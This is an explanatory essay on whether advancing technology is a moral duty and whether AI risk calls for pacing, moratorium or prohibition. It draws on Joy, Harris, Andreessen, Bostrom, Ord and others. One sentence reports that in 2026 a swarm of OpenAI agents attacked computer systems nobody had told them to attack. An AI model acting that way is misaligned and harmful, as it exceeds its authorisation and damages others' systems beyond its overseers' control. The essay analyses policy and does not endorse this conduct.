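# Whether technological progress is a moral duty, and whether AI risks should be managed by control or prohibition

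## The two questions and the main positions

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or designing drugs. The debate over its most advanced forms involves two questions. The first is whether people have a moral duty to advance technology, given how many lives it has saved. The second is whether governments should manage the dangers of AI with rules that let development continue, or should ban the most dangerous kind of system.

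All sides use a few common terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though since September 2026 the US administration has also used the term for AI in general. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The central fear about superintelligence is that companies will build it before anyone knows how to align it, causing an existential catastrophe.

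### Why one answer does not settle the other

The two disputes are separate, because people who favor technological progress disagree about prohibiting AI. Johnnie Moore, an American evangelical leader, signed a 2025 call to ban superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that he also wants the world to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases", and that he thinks superintelligence is immoral and unnecessary for that purpose. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also hopes AI will help cure diseases. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei wants to slow frontier development but opposes halting it.

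The distinction between perfect and imperfect duties, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, explains how Moore can be consistent. A perfect duty, such as keeping a promise, requires a specific act every time. An imperfect duty, such as helping people in need, requires adopting an aim but leaves open when and how much one does for it, so nobody has to give to every charity. If advancing medicine is an imperfect duty, a society can fulfil it by paying for vaccines, hospitals and specialised AI for drug design, and can still prohibit one particular way of seeking the same cures. Only a perfect duty to develop every useful technology, whatever its dangers, would rule out a ban from the start, and such a duty is much harder to defend.

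Conversely, someone may think that nobody ever has a duty to invent anything and still oppose a ban, perhaps because governments could not enforce it or because enforcing it would give them too much power.

The size of the benefits connects the two disputes. The more lives superintelligence would save that less capable tools could not, the greater the loss from a ban. Moore's position therefore depends on the factual claim that specialised tools can deliver the cures, while Amodei's depends on the claim that developers can make very powerful systems safe if they have enough time.

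### The word "progress"

Arguments for a duty to advance technology often persuade partly through the word "progress". Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, objects that people who say "we can't prevent progress" conflate an increase in technological knowledge and tools with things getting better. Because "progress" ordinarily means that things get better, anyone who calls every new tool progress assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a particular tool would be good to acquire.

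One argument holds that people ought to promote progress, that AI development is progress, and that people therefore ought to promote AI development. No single meaning of "progress" makes both premises obvious. If it means a better world, the first premise is hard to deny, but the second is a forecast that needs evidence. If it means more technology, the second premise is true by definition, but the first implies that people ought to promote better nerve gas. It is safer to use "technological progress" to mean growth in what people can do with knowledge and tools, and to ask separately whether that growth makes life better.

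Cautious people can exploit the ambiguity of "progress" as easily as enthusiasts can. Prince Harry, who signed the same call as Moore, told its organisers that the true test of progress is "not how fast we move, but how wisely we steer". By that definition a reckless invention isn't progress, so the enthusiast's case is ruled out before it can be argued.

Grace adds that the slogan is false in either sense. People can stop things from getting better. Whoever brought down the Bronze Age civilisations did so, and anyone who built a machine that destroyed humanity would too. People can also slow the growth of tools. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration's work to make drugs safe slows the pharmaceutical industry. A defender of the slogan might then claim only that nobody can stop a technology completely, but Grace answers that slowing it a lot would usually be enough.

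None of this refutes the optimists. Tools and living standards have improved together for two centuries, which is evidence that the next tool will help too. But that evidence is weaker if the next tool could cause a worse outcome than any earlier tool could have.

### The range of policies

Answers to the policy question fall along a scale. They are easiest to compare from the viewpoint of a company that wants to train a model more capable than any existing one.

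| Policy | What the company would face |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | The government clears obstacles out of the way and may help with money, land or electricity. |
| Ordinary regulation | The company trains the model when it likes. Laws on matters such as privacy, discrimination and product liability apply to its use. |
| Control with pacing | The company works under tests, outside audits or licences, and deliberately slows its gains in capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. |
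| Moratorium | The company waits until a date passes or stated conditions hold. |
| Prohibition | The company may not develop a system of the banned kind, either ever or until stated conditions hold. Other AI work remains legal. |

At the strict end of the scale, a moratorium and a prohibition are hard to tell apart, because they can have the same legal effect when both have conditions attached. Even signatories of the same text disagree about which it demands. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the 2025 call is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Part of the difference between the two positions is that supporters of a moratorium usually assume work will resume, while prohibitionists are content if it never does.

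### From relinquishment to pacing

Bill Joy, cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in an essay for Wired (2000) for giving up dangerous technologies in genetics, robotics, and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms. Joy thought these fields required mainly knowledge, which anyone can copy, whereas nuclear weapons had required scarce materials and government laboratories. He also thought the products of these fields might copy themselves, so that a single accident could spread without limit. Companies were pursuing the new fields for profit, which made them harder to contain than a military programme.

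Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had first rejected two alternatives. Escape into space would leave most people behind, and those who left would probably face the same danger. He also rejected defensive shields. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it would attack the biosphere itself. As precedents for relinquishment, he cited the unilateral US decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons.

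Joy's argument by elimination is weak because his list of options left out strict regulation of work that continues. He acknowledged another weakness, that a ban is harder to verify when the forbidden work closely resembles legitimate work, as it does in these fields. He expected that verification would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy.

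The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril*. He shared Joy's fears, and took some credit for drawing Joy's attention to them, but objected to abandoning whole fields. He argued that cancer patients would lose treatments, that any company or country that gave up would ruin itself economically, and that work would continue underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. He also argued that nanotechnology was the inevitable result of a trend towards miniaturisation across all of technology, so no one could cancel it as if it were a single project.

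Kurzweil did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists never build physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was a design that would require self-replicating devices to get their replication instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulation and new defensive technologies.

He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, and estimated their damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, and replied that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. That helps only if they respond in time. Computer security improved through many attacks and repairs, but a society that fails to contain its first engineered pathogen may have no chance to improve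 its defences.

According to Kurzweil, he and Joy disagreed about "granularity", meaning how broad an area of technology people could and should give up. People now disagree about superintelligence in the same way. Supporters of a ban describe it as narrow because it would leave medical and scientific tools alone. Opponents can adapt Kurzweil's remark about miniaturisation and argue that if superintelligence is simply the result of general improvement in AI, a ban would have to stop that improvement at some earlier point, which someone would have to choose.

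In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that made the choice between control and prohibition concrete. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) reproduces the text. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Governments would meanwhile set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and settle who is liable for harm.

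More than 30,000 people signed the letter, among them Russell, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) answered the obvious objections by arguing that the pause would affect only the few companies able to run such training, that regulators could set the limit by the amount of computation, a rough proxy for a model's power, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The organisers also conceded that the governance work would take longer than six months, so it was unclear what would justify restarting on schedule. No leading laboratory paused its training, and Musk had incorporated a new AI company the same month the letter was published.

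Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. Models of that time had little ability to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to pausing for alignment research, but not to the other half of the plan, since legislators could have set up regulators and liability rules without a more capable model to examine.

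After the 2025 call for a ban, the argument moved inside the industry. Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) notes that the companies had long wanted governments to act quickly but without slowing development. On 12 September 2026 Amodei broke with that position and proposed pacing development. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the idea, but Stokel-Walker notes that none of the three helped to work out the details. Eleven days after Amodei's proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until new federal rules exist.

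Each step on the scale has advocates at the end of 2026. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto equates slower AI with lost lives, advocates acceleration. President Trump leaned the same way in September, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, but the White House has since signed an accord on AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord recommends steps similar to Amodei's own plan to place outside evaluators inside companies. Amodei remains the chief advocate of pacing and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". PauseAI, a movement that the entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a moratorium.

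Prohibition has support in Congress and even among AI companies' staff. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorse the bill. They may be endorsing a broader ban than the bill's title suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence to include systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Ordinary regulation, which the companies once preferred, now appeals most to people who think the whole dispute is misframed.

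### The critics who reject the framing

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued against the framing in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025. The essay starts from the claim that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems. O'Sullivan argues that by warning of extinction, executives cast themselves as the only guardians able to prevent it, a role that requires enormous investment and little outside supervision. O'Sullivan adds that the warnings draw attention away from people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance. The essay reads "We can't stop progress" as "you can't stop us", and argues that treating alignment as the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical.

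Nathalie Maréchal, who writes on technology policy, criticises the supposed duty to build superhuman AI. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) notes that Musk's company SpaceX pitched its June 2026 share offering to investors partly by claiming that such AI is close. She argues that pitches like this reflect a belief that superhuman AI will solve all of humanity's problems, so building it as fast as possible is both a moral imperative and a superb investment. She calls the belief cult-like and thinks its adherents want to replace human labour and democratic government.

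These arguments are about motive, and a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. They also fit some participants badly. Bengio and Russell, for example, have asked for a law that would ban AI companies' main project, and a company gains nothing from such a law. O'Sullivan also claims that superintelligence is a prophecy whose date keeps slipping, a claim that has weakened since he made it. Amodei says AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

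On present harms, the two camps are partly arguing about different things. The Future of Life Institute replied in 2023 that work on present and future dangers is compatible. Many of the measures in its letter, such as audits and liability, would address both. O'Sullivan's complaint, however, is about scarce political attention. He observes that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but reserved its strongest obligations for the largest models.

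The suspicion of self-interest is strongest on the question of pacing. Amodei argues that if companies slow down together, they gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. The leading firms would have reason to like such an arrangement whether or not it made anyone safer.

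## The argument that saving lives makes progress a duty

Even a slowdown that suited the leading AI companies could cost lives, if faster work would have produced cures sooner. A common argument for a duty to advance technology starts from that possibility:

1. Preventable suffering and death are bad.
2. New technology will prevent much of that suffering and death.
3. Delaying the technology therefore costs lives.
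4. People who can prevent great harm at acceptable cost must do so.
5. People must therefore develop the technology, and must not delay it.

Almost nobody disputes step 1, and the history of vaccines, antibiotics and clean water supports step 2 as a claim about technology in general. Step 3 is harder to establish for any particular invention. Delaying an invention leads to more deaths only if it would have worked, reached the people who needed it, and killed fewer people than it saved. Step 4 resembles a principle that the philosopher Peter Singer defended in 1972 with the example of a passer-by who can save a child drowning in a shallow pond. Singer's passer-by risks only muddy clothes, so the example does not settle how much risk is acceptable when a rescue is dangerous.

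### Harris's duty to support research

The bioethicist John Harris argued in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty* (2005) that people are obliged to pursue, support and take part in serious research, above all medical research. He complained that ethics codes treat volunteering for a study as an act beyond duty, and probably a reckless one.

Harris gives two grounds for the duty. The first is the obligation not to harm others, which he extends to preventing harm, because he holds people responsible for serious harms they could reasonably have prevented. Since relieving disease often takes research, he concludes that people must support research. The second is fairness. Nearly everyone alive has gained from past research, if only because vaccination wiped out smallpox, and few people refuse the latest treatment when they fall ill. Harris considers anyone who accepts these benefits without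 contributing to be a free rider.

Harris asks for fairly modest contributions, such as giving a blood sample for research on a disease the donor will never get, or letting a hospital keep tissue from an operation. He compares this with jury service, for which British courts can summon adults and fine those who fail to appear. By the same reasoning, a state could in principle compel people to take part in research, though Harris would use compulsion only as a last resort and does not propose it as a policy.

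He also suggests adding a principle to the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people. It would make research mandatory when the objective is very important and the risk to fully informed, consenting subjects is small. Anyone who cites Harris to support a race to superintelligence would have to show that the race meets those conditions.

The philosopher Iain Brassington disputed both grounds in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research* (2007). He answered the charge of free riding by pointing out that patients already pay for medicine through taxes or insurance. Chan and Harris replied in *Free Riders and Pious Sons* (2008) that someone who pays 50p towards a £10 ride is still taking advantage of others, and that money cannot make up for a shortage of trial volunteers.

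That is a fair answer about clinical trials, but it supports only a duty to do one's share to keep medical research going. It does not show that research must go faster. Ethics committees and drug regulators are also part of the system that produced today's medicines, so people can do their share by supporting research at its present, regulated pace.

Brassington objected to the duty to prevent harm, arguing that research is only one way of rescuing people and that feeding the hungry may matter more. He added that future pain counts for less because it does not hurt yet. Chan and Harris reply that if a child is likely to drown in an unfenced pool tomorrow, the owner must fence it today. Likewise, if someone put a poison in a reservoir and it took effect two centuries later, it would still harm the people who drank it, although none of them exists yet.

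These examples show that the date of a harm makes no difference in itself. But Chan and Harris concede a good deal about rival forms of rescue. They say they never claimed that research takes priority over these, only that people have an obligation to support it, as they do with other public goods. Brassington returned to the dispute in *Defending the Duty to Research?* (2011) and still found their case too weak.

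### Whether slowing AI amounts to killing

Chan and Harris hold that failing to prevent a harm is as bad as causing it directly. Andreessen drew a similar conclusion about AI in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", as Fortune (2023) reported, and called preventing an AI that would have prevented deaths "a form of murder". He expects so much of AI because he thinks medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what humans and machines could achieve together, as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023).

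The next day, a commentary in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives AI might end. He can answer the first question, since a pause on general-purpose models would also delay their medical uses, even if nobody intended that, but the second is more damaging to his argument.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether killing is worse than letting die. In 1967 Philippa Foot observed that people see a moral difference between leaving the starving unfed and sending them poisoned food. James Rachels replied in 1975 with two cases. In the first, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. In the second, a man plans to do the same, but finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels judged the two men equally bad and concluded that the difference between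 killing and letting die does not matter morally in itself. But both men wanted the boy dead, and their motive is so vicious that it may obscure a difference that matters in other cases.

Andreessen accuses people of stopping others from inventing cures. This is a more serious charge than never inventing one, which is at most a failure to rescue people. If a man on a beach holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns, he has done something worse than the sunbathers who didn't help, and many people would say he killed the swimmer.

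But the reason for stopping a lifeguard matters. If the lifeguard was about to drive a truck through a crowd to reach a swimmer, the man who stopped the truck is not a murderer, even if the swimmer dies. Officials who slow AI because they reasonably fear that it will kill people are in the same position. If their fear is baseless, they may have done something gravely wrong, but they haven't committed murder in the ordinary sense, which requires an intention to kill or something close to it.

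Andreessen's claim would not justify speed even if letting people die were as bad as killing them. Deaths that AI caused would then count exactly as much as deaths it failed to prevent, and the better policy would be whichever led to fewer deaths overall. If killing is worse, the case for caution is stronger, because deaths caused by a dangerous system would count for more than deaths from uncured diseases. On either view, the case for speed depends on how likely AI is to kill people and how many it would save.

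### How much the duty demands, and of whom

Sandra Shapshay and Kenneth Pimple accept that medical research is an important good. In *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* (2007), they argue that Harris's two grounds, helping others and repaying what others have done for us, leave people free to choose when, where and how they do either. On this view, someone who gives generously to famine relief but never joins a medical trial has done nothing wrong.

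Chan and Harris reply to Brassington that an obligation can exist even if nobody can say how much it requires, and they give charity as an example. But charity is the standard example of an imperfect duty, so the comparison supports Shapshay and Pimple.

Some duties to rescue leave no choice. Singer's passer-by must save the drowning child because the danger is obvious, helping takes little sacrifice and is almost certain to work, and nobody else is there. A manufacturer with a warehouse full of vaccine during an epidemic is in a similar position. A chemist choosing between research projects has more freedom, because most projects fail and other chemists could take up the one that succeeds. The duty therefore becomes stricter as an invention gets closer to use, and distributing existing cures is usually a stricter duty than looking for new ones.

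Chan and Harris divide the duty between individuals and society. They imagine that beachgoers have paid for a lifeguard, but the lifeguard has wandered off and a swimmer is drowning. Having paid does not excuse the beachgoers from saving the swimmer, but one rescuer is enough, and a person who cannot swim may help in another way. By this reasoning, no particular scientist has to work on cancer, provided that enough people do. The state's duty is harder to escape, because it can raise taxes and fund the work that individuals leave undone.

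The individual duty is easier to defend when the burden on each person is tiny. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* bases a duty to support research with health records on "easy rescue", meaning help that places very little burden on the helper. Other duties can still override this one, for instance if the research would make an injustice worse. *Inclusion of Residual Tissue in Biobanks* describes a practical use of the idea, in which hospitals could store leftover tissue for research unless patients object, instead of asking each patient first.

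Harris says that the benefits of research must be shared as widely and fairly as possible, and that the duty to take part in research is not a duty to help industry profit from people's decency. A company that appeals to this duty when it argues against regulation therefore also commits itself to making its cures widely available.

The philosopher Hans Jonas rejected a stricter duty in a 1969 essay on experiments with human subjects. He distinguished between saving a society and improving it. He argued that a state at war may conscript soldiers because its survival is at stake. Cancer and heart disease are terrible for their victims, but a society can survive them, so it may not demand the same sacrifices to cure them. He concluded that "progress is an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment", and that there is nothing sacred about its pace. He also thought a society that pursued cures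 ruthlessly could lose the moral values that made the cures worth having.

Harris's work contains a powerful reply. He points out that AIDS killed three million people in 2003 and says it is unethical to stand by while this happens. In their joint paper, he and Chan add that a person who dies loses everything, and it is no comfort to the dying that society will carry on. This shows that ordinary deaths matter as much as deaths in a disaster, but not that a society may impose sacrifices on some people to prevent the deaths of others, which was Jonas's main concern. Jonas also thought it would be wrong to leave a disease uncured through sheer neglect, so his position is closer to an imperfect duty than the word "optional" suggests.

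### From curing disease to building general AI

A duty to cure disease is a duty to reach a goal, so it requires a particular method only if that method is necessary, or so much better than the alternatives that choosing another would sacrifice many lives. Harris says that research becomes obligatory because it is, "in many circumstances", a necessary part of relieving need. He also says the duty covers only research that has a realistic hope of concrete benefits for people.

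Specialised AI can already do important medical science. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold cannot run a laboratory or decide which disease to study. A general system that could do these things might find cures that specialised tools would miss. If so, the argument from saving lives gives a reason to build one.

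To count the extra lives that general AI would save, suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and that specialised tools would produce a cure in fifteen years but general AI would produce one in ten. A permanent ban on general AI would lead to five million extra deaths. A two-year pause would delay the cure from year ten to year twelve and lead to two million. Both numbers are enormous, but much smaller than the fifteen million that someone would get by blaming the ban for every death before the cure. The ban would lead to fewer extra deaths if both cures had to go through the same slow clinical trials, and more if general AI also cured diseases that specialised tools never could.

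### What delay has cost

Some delays have led to deaths, and economists have tried to estimate how many. The best-known example is Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated what India lost by not introducing Golden Rice between 2002 and 2012. They took their pessimistic scenario, in which the rice does relatively little good, from an earlier study of vitamin A deficiency in India. They assumed that farmers would adopt the rice gradually, and they discounted future benefits by 3 per cent a year. On these assumptions, the ten-year delay led to the loss of 1.4 million disability-adjusted life years, or 2.0 million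 without discounting. This unit counts years of health lost to illness and disability as well as years lost to early death.

The two economists then asked how much harm regulators must have feared for the delay to make sense. They valued each life year at only $500, which put the net benefit of immediate approval at $2.76 billion. Against this they set the value of waiting for more information. They assumed an even chance that the fears would prove unfounded, in which case India would get the benefits late, after an expected wait of ten years. Discounting for the wait makes this option worth

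0.5 × $2.76 billion × 0.1 / (0.02955 + 0.1) ≈ $1.07 billion,

where 0.1 is the yearly rate at which the uncertainty might end and 0.02955 is the discount rate in continuous form. Waiting was the better choice only if regulators put the possible harm above the difference between the two figures, about $1.7 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this sum as a measure of the opponents' influence. By itself it does not show that the fears were mistaken. For that they rely on scientific reviews that found no harm to human health from genetically modified crops.

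Critics objected that the rice was not ready in 2002 and that there were other ways to treat the deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, answered that experienced breeders had expected it to be ready by then, and that regulation had slowed the breeding itself. Because regulators approved each genetic insertion separately, breeders had to choose one and cross it into local varieties step by step, when they could have tested several in parallel. Wesseler and Zilberman also replied that the deficiency had persisted in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa despite the other treatments.

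The reply makes it plausible that regulation caused part of the delay, but the estimate attributes the whole decade to regulation. There were also breeding problems. In 2017 Indian scientists reported that one version of the trait had stunted a popular local variety and sharply cut its yield. If the rice would not have been ready until 2007, say, the opposition would account for far fewer than 1.4 million lost life years. Even so, Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used the figure to argue that opponents bear responsibility for the harm.

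The evidence on German nuclear power is stronger, because the plants had already been running for decades. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from power plants and machine learning to estimate how the plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and they estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because of deaths from air pollution.

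Those numbers depend on modelling choices. Jarvis and colleagues' 2019 working paper had put the cost higher, at about $12 billion a year. That earlier version is also the source of the widely quoted toll of 1,100 extra deaths a year, reported in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. In both versions, the shutdown cost more than it saved by reducing accident risk. The economists could compare the two because engineers have decades of experience with reactors, but nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. The German deaths came from burning more coal, so replacing the reactors with cleaner power would have avoided many of them.

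Delay in approving thalidomide prevented a disaster in the United States. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. When an American company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration repeatedly asked for better evidence of its safety. In November 1961 Grünenthal withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs. The United States had only 17 confirmed cases because the American company could not sell the drug, though it had given samples to doctors.

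When Kelsey first objected, she doubted the company's data but did not know about the birth defects. Reports of nerve damage later added to her doubts. Waiting was valuable because the drug was already in use in other countries, where its tragic effects provided the decisive evidence. A delay in AI development would need some other source of information, such as tests on less dangerous systems, especially if the first serious failure could affect every country at once.

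Thalidomide is an easy case for caution partly because other sedatives were available. Delaying a cure for a deadly disease does far more harm than delaying another sedative. Congress responded to the scandal with a 1962 law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had harmed patients on balance. The number of new drugs also fell in Britain, so the law probably explains only part of the decline.

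## Whether the long-term future favours speed or caution

Estimates of the harm from delays in medicine include patients who are alive now or soon will be. Some philosophers also count people who might live millions of years from now, which changes the comparison between speed and caution. They hold an impersonal view, on which the good in possible future lives matters even if those people's existence depends on our choices. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for how they affect particular people, usually those who are alive now or sure to exist.

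### Bostrom's comparison of delay and extinction

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying space settlement. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. Computers powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. On these figures, each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. If only biological humans count, and ten billion could live around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

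Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to produce as much wellbeing as possible, should put safety far ahead of speed, even though this seems to be an overwhelming argument for speed. Delay makes the good future start later, whereas extinction prevents it entirely. If that future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout, a ten-year delay would lose ten years of it. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would gain 1 per cent of a billion years, or ten million years. Bostrom therefore held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

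The comparison also requires that later lives count as much as earlier ones. Bostrom allowed for some discounting of future goods, but even 1 per cent a year overturns his figure. At that rate, a one-year delay loses about 1 per cent of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies roughly one year of delay. Few philosophers would discount lives in this way. The economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh argues against it in the Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), noting that at 5 per cent a year, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all eight billion people alive today.

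The philosopher David Thorstad challenges another assumption, that humanity will be safe once it survives the present dangers. If humanity instead faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last only about four more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds about five years of value. A figure close to Bostrom's ten million years requires the present to be a "time of perils", a short period of high risk followed by a long period of safety.

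Bostrom's conclusion is also weaker on a person-affecting view. He estimated in 2003 that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. If some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, speed matters too, because others will die of old age before it arrives. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance that some will live that long below 1 per cent. He returned to the trade-off in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

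### What a head start is worth

Bostrom assumed that reaching the good future sooner is better, other things being equal. The philosopher Toby Ord found, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, that whether sooner is better depends on how humanity ends.

Ord plots the value humanity produces per year at time t as a curve, v(t). The area under the curve up to humanity's end at time T is the value of the whole future. If a burst of progress puts civilisation *a* years ahead in everything, including science, wealth and morals, humanity skips the next *a* years of the curve and continues from a later point.

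If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, skipping ahead leaves room for *a* extra years at the far end. Humanity loses a slice of value at today's level and gains a slice at the final level, so the change is about

a × (v(T) − v(0)).

But the end may come from something people invent. In that case it arrives *a* years sooner, like everything else, and nothing replaces the slice that people skipped. The change is about

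−a × v(0).

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares advancing progress to skipping a good early song on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

For example, suppose humanity has 1,000 years left, and that value rises steadily from 1 unit a year now to 10 units a year at the end. The whole future is worth 5,500 units. Ord's formulas then give these results:

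| Change | If the end date is fixed | If progress brings the end sooner |
|---|---|---|
| One-year head start | Gain of 9 units | Loss of 1 unit |
| All progress permanently 1 per cent faster | Gain of about 45 units | Loss of about 54 units |
| One percentage point more chance of having this future at all | Gain of 55 units | Gain of 55 units |

If the future lasted a million years and value still rose from 1 to 10, a one-year head start would be worth the same 9 units, but the extra percentage point of survival would be worth 55,000. Bostrom's preference for safety therefore still holds under Ord's analysis. The value of a permanent speed-up grows with the length of the future, but Ord suspects that most apparent speed-ups are only head starts. Farming, for instance, began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who invented it first probably only made it happen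 earlier.

Ord objects that advocates of faster progress rely on evidence that progress has improved people's lives, which doesn't show whether speeding it up will also bring forward humanity's end. He thinks economists missed this problem because their models usually have no end date, so there is always later progress to bring forward. He says he is not arguing that progress is bad.

But the two possibilities may not be equally important. In the example, a head start gains nine times as much in the good case as it loses in the bad one, so it is a good bet unless the chance that progress would bring the end sooner is above 90 per cent. For a permanent speed-up, that threshold falls to about 45 per cent.

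### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Natural disasters are unlikely to end humanity soon. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, cites an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. If humanity ends within the next few thousand years, its own inventions will probably be the cause. Still, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress usually makes survival more likely.

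They start from the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, and assume that it depends on which technologies exist. Total risk then depends on how long people spend at each level of technology, and faster growth shortens that time. For example, if the hazard is 1 per cent a year until people develop defences that remove it, and those defences are 50 years away, the chance of survival is about 61 per cent. If everything develops twice as fast, the danger lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78 per cent. Ord's simplest model assumes that an advance brings the end closer, but he allows that an advance could be good if it skipped some of the risk.

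Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard can eventually fall because safety is a luxury. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the income. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more income for safety. On this account, risk first rises and then falls, as pollution does in some models of economic development. In a simulation with a present hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity's chance of surviving is about 65 per cent, and suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

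The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of income adds less wellbeing than the one before, people eventually spend enough on safety for the risk of catastrophe to fall towards zero. Otherwise they never do, and catastrophe is certain in the long run however fast or slowly technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that a society can reduce the risk from new technology without becoming poorer than it was before.

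The model assumes as well that danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from inventing one, speed may make no difference. A person who must pull the trigger six times in Russian roulette gains nothing by doing it quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study this by making the hazard proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. Because faster development also spends less time at each level, the total risk from each advance is proportional to

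speed^(ζ − 1).

Doubling the speed therefore leaves the risk unchanged if ζ is 1 and doubles it if ζ is 2. The higher value might apply if running many experiments at once left too little time to learn from any of them. Richer societies' spending on safety can widen the range in which speed helps, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that this effect is uncertain. If danger comes only from inventing things, stopping invention altogether is safest.

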